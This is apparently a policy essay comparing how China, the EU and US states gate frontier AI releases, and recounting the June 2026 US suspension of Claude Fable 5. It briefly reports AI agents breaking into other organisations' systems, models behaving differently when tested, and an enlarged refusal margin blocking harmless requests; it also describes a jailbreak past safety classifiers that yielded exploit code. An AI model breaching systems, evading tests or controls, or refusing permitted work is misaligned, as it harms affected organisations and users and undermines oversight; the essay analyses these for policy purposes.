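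In 2024, TC260 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these risks, and the requirements of the 2025 standard omit the passage. The standard does include instructions for companies to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change what a model does) and to monitor for attacks on the model.

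Other Chinese rules go a little further than the filing standard. A draft from August 2025 would require expert ethics review of research on highly autonomous decision systems, and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that October added a clause on AI ethics and risk monitoring. But the September 2025 guidance on emergencies still lists serious violations of socialist values and large data leaks as its examples of major incidents, according to Mondaq. In July 2026, the government's planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law. By late 2026, none of these steps had added a test for catastrophic risk to the filing standard.

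### Publishing the weights abroad

The Interim Measures apply the duty to services for the mainland public and never mention publishing weights. On the ordinary reading of the text, a company in Hangzhou that uploads its weights to an American website is not providing such a service, so it can publish first and file later, or never file. If it also opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to file the chatbot. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas while waiting for a decision at home.

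The rule can still apply to a model that runs outside the company's servers. Three of the services that completed filing in September and October 2026 run on the user's phone. Under the 2025 standard, the user must activate such a service through an official channel, and the phone must screen the model's output for keywords, keep safety logs, and receive updates whenever it goes online. These conditions are workable for an app that a company maintains, but nobody could enforce them against someone who has downloaded only the model's weights.

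The 2024 document partly closed this gap by requiring providers building a public service on another company's model to choose one that had already completed filing. An unfiled open-weight model could still circulate among hobbyists, but no Chinese company could lawfully build a public chatbot on it. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat this rule, although the Interim Measures still require models to come from "lawful sources".

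### Does it show that approval can work at scale?

The registry has grown quickly. The figures for 2024 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
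| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color points out that these are counts of services, not models or companies. The 133 new filings in two months still average about two a day.

China's experience gives people who favour approval before release evidence against a common objection, that officials would be too slow and would stifle the industry. The regulator was struggling with the volume of filings in 2024, according to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, but the yearly number has since gone up, and hundreds of millions of people use the services. The Chinese case also shows that developers will hand over test accounts, including accounts without filters, and that a government can keep a service off the market while it waits for a better version.

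On a sceptical reading, China has shown only that officials can screen content. A trained reviewer can judge an answer about Tiananmen Square in seconds, but OpenAI's experts needed more than a day to find out whether Astra could break into a browser. An office that handles two filings a day could not run a test like that for each one.

The sceptics are right about the evidence, but the number of services matters less than it seems to. Very few of the 1,245 could be near the frontier, so a regulator worried about catastrophe could approve most of them quickly and spend months on a handful. It would still lack a test that settles whether those few are safe, and China's experience doesn't help with that.

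The police inspections of 2026 suggest that even the present checks may be shallow. More than 60 per cent of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, although their services had completed filing or registration. Leading developers had left the vetting and training of outsourced data labellers entirely to contractors. Companies submit their labelling rules for review, so a reviewer could have approved rules that nobody was enforcing. The ministry's bureau said that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety. It also said that most operators concentrate on getting models to "say fewer wrong things" and neglect the security of their systems and data.

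### Dong Ting's case for verifiable safety

In August 2026, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued for a different kind of evidence in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. The paper first objects that American institutions largely write the standards for frontier safety while American companies build the products, and that outsiders can't tell who checked a model before its release. Dong argued that terms like "safety case" can then serve to protect those companies from foreign competitors. The paper adds that Washington has little reason to believe a Chinese safety pledge that nobody outside China can verify.

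Dong thinks cooperation should come before trust, contrary to the usual advice. During the Cold War, the two sides could limit their weapons without trusting each other because seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections let each check on the other. For AI, Dong wants tests before release for the most troubling abilities, including writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people. Third parties should be able to repeat these tests. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography can prove some of these facts to an outsider without revealing the model's weights.

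This would be useful even between countries that agree on very little. A record that identifies the model, for instance, would make it harder for a developer to have one version tested and sell another. But even a perfect record would not make up for a poor test. Dong accepts that governments will keep arguing about where to draw red lines and whose test data to use, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Dong therefore calls for continuous checks that rivals design together, instead of a single certificate.

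Dong doesn't discuss China's filing system, which would do badly by this standard. Companies write many of the test questions, the regulator doesn't publish its own, and no foreign laboratory can repeat the assessment. The tests also don't cover writing attack code, the first ability on Dong's list. An American official can learn from a filing number that a Chinese model satisfied the CAC, but can learn very little about whether the model could attack a power grid.

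## European and US state laws that require evidence without prior approval

The European Union (EU) and the American states with frontier AI laws mostly require developers to file evidence but not to wait for approval, so a developer can release a new model on the day it files. In China, by contrast, a company has to wait for a filing number before it opens its chatbot to the public.

Several of these laws can apply to the same release. For example, a hypothetical San Francisco company that earns $4 billion a year plans to make a new model, Marmot, available to the public on 1 March 2028. Nearly all the duties described here will apply by that date. Marmot took 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and will run on the company's own servers.

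### Which models the laws cover

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also give smaller models this designation. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of their requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

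*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between the two thresholds and only three above the higher one. More models may exceed the higher threshold, since many developers don't disclose how much computation they use. Marmot exceeds both thresholds.

### The European model report

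The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives few details, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed, and Meta had not, according to *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025).

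If Marmot's developer has signed, it must do the following:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that Marmot will pass the threshold.
2. It adopts a safety framework within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release. The framework sets tiers of risk, based on measurable abilities, and explains which risks the company will accept.
3. It tests Marmot for four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people on a large scale. Outside evaluators test it too.
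4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they aren't, it must hold Marmot back, add safeguards and assess it again.
5. It gives a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day of release.

The report must justify the company's decision and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes the test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from the outside evaluators. The report is close to a safety case. The four risks cover much of what the Chinese filing standard leaves out.

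Step 4 is a release condition, but the developer writes the criteria and judges whether it has met them. The AI Office receives the report, but the developer doesn't need its approval. The condition is still stricter than some companies' own policies were. Campos noted in August 2025 that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to pass a risk threshold with temporary safeguards when the permanent ones weren't ready.

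The report can also be late. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. Marmot's full report could arrive on 22 March, three weeks after the public started using Marmot. Campos complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 long before publishing its system card, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests had come first. The interim report would at least make a company commit to an explanation before it saw how the release went.

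### Models that resemble an older one

The Code requires less evidence for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Suppose the company also makes a smaller and cheaper version, Marmot Mini. The company can treat Mini as similarly safe for a given risk if it foresees no materially different way for Mini to cause harm, Mini scores no higher than Marmot on relevant quick benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

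Mini then needs no outside evaluation for that risk. If Mini qualifies on every risk, the company can also skip the public summary and the six-monthly updates to its report. The exemption is sensible in Campos's example, where a developer releases three sizes of a model at once, because the outside testers can concentrate on the largest.

But a low benchmark score is better evidence of a model's capabilities than of its behaviour. OpenAI's Astra did much better than its predecessor in one test of unauthorised attacks and much worse in another. Two models with equal benchmark scores could also behave differently in such tests, and a developer that skipped the outside evaluation would be less likely to discover the difference.

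The older model may not have had a full assessment either. Under the Code, developers can use any model that was on the market before July 2025 as a reference if they know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This matters less each year as new models surpass those from 2025.

### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Marmot's developer the maximum fine would be 120 million dollars.

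The Commission can use this power to stop a model only after its release. It would have to gather evidence, and it may first hold a formal discussion with the developer. Because Marmot runs on its developer's servers, a withdrawal could take effect quickly once the developer agreed or gave in. Users in Chicago could keep using Marmot, since the Commission's powers cover only the European market.

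### High-risk systems and self-assessment

The AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk, such as hiring, school admissions and border control. Suppose a software firm in Lyon builds a program on Marmot to rank job applicants. As the program's provider, the firm must complete a conformity assessment before selling it.

For this assessment, the firm documents how it manages risks, which data it used, how accurate the program is and how a person can override it. It then signs a declaration that the program meets the Act's requirements and adds the CE mark, which is also used on toys. The firm may not sell the program without these steps, so they are formally a condition of release. For hiring software, however, the firm does the whole assessment itself.

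The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and providers assess their own systems in seven of them. In the eighth, biometrics (such as face recognition), an outside certifier called a notified body must examine the system unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. High-risk AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through that existing process.

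The duties for the eight areas were due to start in August 2026, but the official standards were not ready. An amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The firm in Lyon would therefore have to comply in March 2028, while the maker of a medical device containing AI would have until August.

### What the American states require

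California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. Congress is considering some bills that would override such laws and others that would preserve them.

| Law | In force from | What must exist on release day | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework and a transparency report | No one has to; the state can act on violations |
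| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No one has to; the state can act on violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | The same two documents, plus a disclosure statement and a fee | An outside auditor, once a year |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | January 2027 for SB 813 | Nothing | A verification organisation, if the developer wants one |

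The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires little in the transparency report. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer as large as Marmot's must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describe how far outsiders took part. It can publish all this in a system card "before, or concurrently with" the release.

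The Act does not prescribe a test or a passing score, so developers decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer could meet the reporting duty by honestly describing a weak test. The Act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

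The strictest condition in SB 315 is that, from January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This condition can apply before training, earlier than almost any other requirement in the state laws. However, the Act's list of what the statement must contain begins with the company's name, its offices and anyone who owns 5 per cent of it. A developer can therefore violate the Act by failing to name a shareholder, even though a test result showing serious danger would not by itself make a release illegal.

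Legislators have tried to require more. According to CSIS, New York removed mandatory third-party evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Both laws now only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes that requirement.

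### Use inside the company

Under SB 315, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so Marmot's developer could use the model on its own code for months before it had to produce a transparency report. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring a large developer's framework to cover internal use. The company must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 imposes a similar duty.

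The agency might not hear about an incident like the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", but most incidents count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. The breach caused none of these, so it would qualify only if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

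The European Code has a lower threshold. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of knowing, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so a report on a model covered by the Code would have been due by 25 July.

### Who could stop Marmot

| Stage | Who could stop it | Who receives evidence without a veto |
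|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | The Commission, which gets a notice and the safety framework |
| Use by staff | The developer | Emergency agencies in California and Illinois |
| Release on 1 March 2028 | The developer | The AI Office, outside evaluators and anyone who reads the transparency reports |
| After release | The developer; the Commission, within the EU | State attorneys general, who can seek fines |
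| Yearly audit | The developer | The auditor and Illinois officials |
| Sale of the hiring program in Lyon | The software firm before the sale; national regulators afterwards | None |

Until the release, the developer is the only party in the table that can stop Marmot itself on safety grounds. An outside evaluator that found something alarming on 29 February could put it in a report. The developer would then have to explain to the AI Office how it had taken the finding into account, but it could still release Marmot to the public the next day.

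The developer's employees may be a stronger check than the table suggests, because they know whether the published account is true. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting channels among Illinois's additions. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, a decision CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

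### Enforcement so far

Most of these powers are too new to have been used. The Commission's powers took effect in August 2026, the RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect in January 2027, and the first Illinois audits will follow in 2028. Only SB 53 has been in force for most of a year. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have publicly fined a developer or ordered a model withdrawn under these laws. When the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls.

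Campos expected European enforcement to be gradual. He thought the AI Office would begin with discussions and that companies would have to meet perhaps three-quarters of the Code's commitments by mid-2026. He also thought that fining a holdout such as Meta might take a year or more and end up in court. An absence of fines would therefore be weak evidence, for now, of how well companies comply.

These laws could improve considerably on voluntary practice. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *AI Safety Index*, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

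### Who chooses and pays the auditor

From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a new phase of regulation, in which companies have to prove that their risk controls work, not just describe them. The audit requirement is a real advance on SB 53. However, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and followed its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The audit report on Marmot also might not appear until the end of 2028, when a newer model may have replaced it.

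The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars either from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the findings. These rules prevent the most blatant abuses, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, as does a Shariah scholar paid by the bank. There are also very few large developers, so losing one client could cost a specialist auditor much of its income.

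The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, without redactions, but may require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes the report with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety. State officials get the redacted copy, and the Act allows redactions even when they ask for access to the report.

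Illinois has no system for accrediting these auditors. The Act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and leaves the developer to decide whether an auditor qualifies.

California regulates AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed two bills in September 2026: AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813, which covers organisations that assess AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework under which a state agency will set requirements for these organisations, including appropriate expertise. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write the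 safety standards themselves and the procedures for suspending auditors.

The two states' rules would work better together. Illinois could require its auditors to be on a register like California's. Auditors would then have to worry about the state striking them off, not only about losing the client. Neither state has a public body assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers, which would remove the developer's power over the auditor. The main objection to public assignment is that so few people can do this work that officials might struggle to find anyone suitable. The European Code allows for this shortage by letting a developer proceed without a qualified evaluator if it searched early, found none, and takes the extra uncertainty into account.

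Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups behind the Code, has said that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. The Code defines independence more strictly than SB 315. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The Code suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations, whereas Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra. After the release, the developer must also give a number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators are probably the most independent, since they don't need the developer's money, though the developer still selects them.

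Careless auditors are hard to hold to account. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A person harmed by Marmot therefore could not use the Act to sue the auditor who had approved the company's procedures. The developer could sue under its contract, but few clients sue over a report that was too favorable. Anyone else would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, and American courts have often refused to let people who were not an auditor's clients sue over a report they relied on.

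### Disclosure and liability as a substitute for approval

Those who oppose prior approval can argue that disclosure and liability together are enough. A developer knows more about its model than any official does, and if it has to pay for the harm the model causes, it has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Disclosure helps victims prove their case, because a published framework shows what the company knew and promised. Developers don't have to wait for an overworked agency, and a mistaken rule doesn't delay all of them at once.

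This argument is persuasive for harms that are frequent and moderate, such as bad medical advice or leaked customer data, because courts can compare the cases and the developer can pay. It is much less persuasive for the catastrophes that the state laws define, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth 10 billion dollars plans a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing 100 billion dollars of damage. The developer can lose at most 10 billion, so its expected loss is 100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend 300 million on a safeguard that removed the danger entirely, even though the safeguard would prevent 1 billion dollars of expected harm.

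The fines in the state laws hardly change this calculation. Illinois can fine a developer up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. Marmot's developer earns 1 million dollars about every two hours and would earn the European maximum fine of 120 million in eleven days.

Critics of liability usually object that it acts only after the harm, but its defenders can answer that fear of a lawsuit also leads a factory owner to fix a boiler before it explodes. That fear works only if the owner expects to have something left to lose after an explosion, and if the victims can prove which boiler caused the harm. Someone who used Marmot to help make a pathogen might leave no evidence linking the pathogen to Marmot.

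Prior approval has its own weakness, since an official who examined Marmot in February 2028 would have much the same imperfect tests as the developer. But the decision would be made by someone who doesn't profit from the release. In Europe, the Commission can already make that decision, and it will have most of the relevant evidence by the day Marmot comes out. If the full report were due a month earlier and the Commission could object during that month, it could block a model's release rather than only withdraw the model afterward.

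## The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, three days after its release. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer the day the department acted. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any plan to license AI models.

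### A voluntary order on 2 June

The order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending computer systems against attackers who use AI, but one section on new models directs officials to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials must also design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

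The same section explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump had been due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May. He put it off because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI czar (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

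The disclaimer applies only to the section it appears in, and a later clause preserves every power that existing law gives to a government department, including Commerce's power over exports. A developer could easily have mistaken the disclaimer for a promise that it would never need permission to release a model.

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes. Anthropic released its models on 9 June, almost two months earlier.

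### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. The company therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Fable 5 was the public version. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check each conversation for requests about hacking or sensitive biology. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to The Indian Express. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release a model of this kind.

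At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. American export law also treats transferring controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

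Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, even though the order didn't apply to them.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

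The version with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because Anthropic knows who its Mythos customers are and export controls mainly restrict who gets the technology.

### The evidence on each side

Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says these tests showed that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. When it released the model, Anthropic said that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and probably a universal one eventually.

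The government reportedly acted on a single finding. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's security team told the White House about the finding, according to InfoQ (2026).

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter but described it differently. Reuters, in a report carried as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg, in a report carried by News Times (2026), said he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts could be true, since Lutnick could name a danger without giving evidence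 for it. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

| | Anthropic | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Thousands of hours of attempts to defeat the safeguards; later, tests of whether other models could match Amazon's results | Amazon's report of one way past the safeguards |
| What it said this showed | Fable 5 added little risk beyond that of models already on the market | Foreign military intelligence might use the models |
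| What it left unproven | That nobody would find a universal jailbreak | That the bypass would give an intelligence service anything new |

After the shutdown, Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration. It names eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

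This is the strongest evidence that either side has published, because an official with Amazon's report and access to GPT-5.5 could repeat the comparison. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Its first statement, on the evening of the order, mentioned minor vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. Anthropic also reports that the government's own testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's summary of their verdict.

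### What counts as a serious jailbreak

Part of the disagreement came from how Anthropic had set its classifiers. Classifiers that blocked only dangerous requests would miss some of them, so the company set its own to also block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

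A user who gets around the classifier may therefore get only help that falls within the margin, such as routine defensive work. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this category. A narrow harmful jailbreak is worse because it unlocks one dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

On this view, one successful bypass does not prove that Fable 5 is dangerous, because a bypass can breach the safety margin without reaching the dangerous capabilities behind it. This holds only if Anthropic drew the boundary of the margin correctly. Officials who doubted that it had done so had some reason for concern, because the model did write an exploit, even if weaker models could have written it too.

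Developers and governments had no agreed way to settle such an argument. Anthropic has since proposed that they score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what people can already do with available tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right, and low on the second if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic says. Anthropic hasn't published a score for it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scheme, which would also be used to judge them. The scheme doesn't say how high a score should be before a government acts. Still, if Commerce and Anthropic had agreed on these four questions before the launch, they would have known what to test on the first evening.

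### The case for acting on suspicion

The government has published very little of its reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for the order. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5, and its safeguards stop the public from using them. If Amazon found one gap in those safeguards, there could be others, and a foreign intelligence service that found a more useful one would not report it. If the government had waited for proof of the danger, it might not have had any until an attack happened.

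A suspension can also be reversed. Suppose that switching off Fable 5 costs Anthropic and its customers $1 billion, and that a successful attack on a power grid would cost $50 billion. The suspension would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than 2 percentage points, even if officials thought an attack was unlikely.

Anthropic in effect answers that the suspension would not lower the chance by nearly that much. If GPT-5.5 can do the same things, an attacker can use GPT-5.5 instead. And if every frontier model has narrow jailbreaks, as Anthropic believes, then finding one in Fable 5 is no evidence that Fable 5 is more dangerous than the models the government left alone. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

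Anthropic also objected that one narrow finding did not justify recalling a product it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people." Some of them used it to fix the kind of flaws that attackers look for. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, since it was preparing to go public after being valued at $965 billion.

A suspension of a few days would be easy to defend on this evidence, because government testers could have used the time to repeat Amazon's work on other models. Keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks is harder to defend. If the comparison held up, officials needed another reason to think this model was different, and they have not published one, though they may have had classified evidence.

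In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. No published evidence shows that the June order was a punishment for that refusal. But without a published standard that applied to every developer, the government couldn't easily show that the order had nothing to do with it.

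### An export law used as a release condition

Export rules usually cover physical goods, such as advanced chips. The Commerce Department can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use it. The letter to Anthropic cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its authority over emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

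A licence requirement is a true release condition, but this one came three days after the launch, so it worked first as a recall and then as a condition for re-release. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

The order also applied to use inside the company, as few AI laws do. It immediately barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using Fable 5, but American engineers could still use it.

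The order worked within hours because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the weights, the order would have been about as hard to enforce as the old American export controls on encryption software.

Commerce did not say what evidence it would require to grant a licence. China's internet regulator does use a published standard with a pass mark, though the test may be weak. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what the factual basis for the risk was, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to withdraw the order. They also asked whether it had bypassed a legal requirement to consult other agencies and give public notice before imposing controls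 on an emerging technology.

The order may not have been lawful. Anthropic's customers use the models only through its servers, and export specialists told Reuters that the export regulations do not control this kind of remote access. The regulations let an affected company appeal, but the appeal goes to an under secretary in the same department. A court could have decided whether the order was lawful, but Anthropic complied and negotiated. A lawsuit might have kept its best models offline for much longer than eighteen days.

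Other developers now have to plan for a similar letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. A company that could check nationality reliably might keep serving Americans under such an order, but it would first have to collect identity documents from millions of people.

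### The conditions for return

Lutnick set out three conditions in a letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw and DW summarised. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported.

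When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, he cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests that the risk had fallen since 12 June. If so, the new classifier or the promises probably reduced it. Lutnick also wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Neither statement specifies what another developer would have to show.

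The promise about future models matters most because it gives officials a say in how Anthropic prepares its next releases, although Congress has passed no law giving them one. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

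Anthropic still wants a law that lets the government block unsafe deployments. It said on the day of the order that this should happen through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, works under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. Those two agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, but not the power to refuse permission to release them.

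The Fable 5 episode shows that such testing does not guarantee that a model can stay deployed. Government testers examined the safeguards before the launch, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had received the government's approval to deploy the model, though it is unclear what that approval consisted of. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, suspended the model.

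Formal licensing, which its opponents usually describe as a burden on developers, would also have constrained the government. Officials could still have revoked a licence when new evidence arrived, as regulators do with drugs and aircraft, but they would normally have had to give reasons and hear the company's reply.

The administration has also gone ahead with another part of the June order. On 14 July it launched the Gold Eagle Initiative, which sets up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws with the help of AI companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Initiative implementing AI cybersecurity clearinghouse rules*. Repairing flaws could reduce the harm from a jailbroken model, because attackers can't use a flaw that has already been repaired, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model should be released.

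### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

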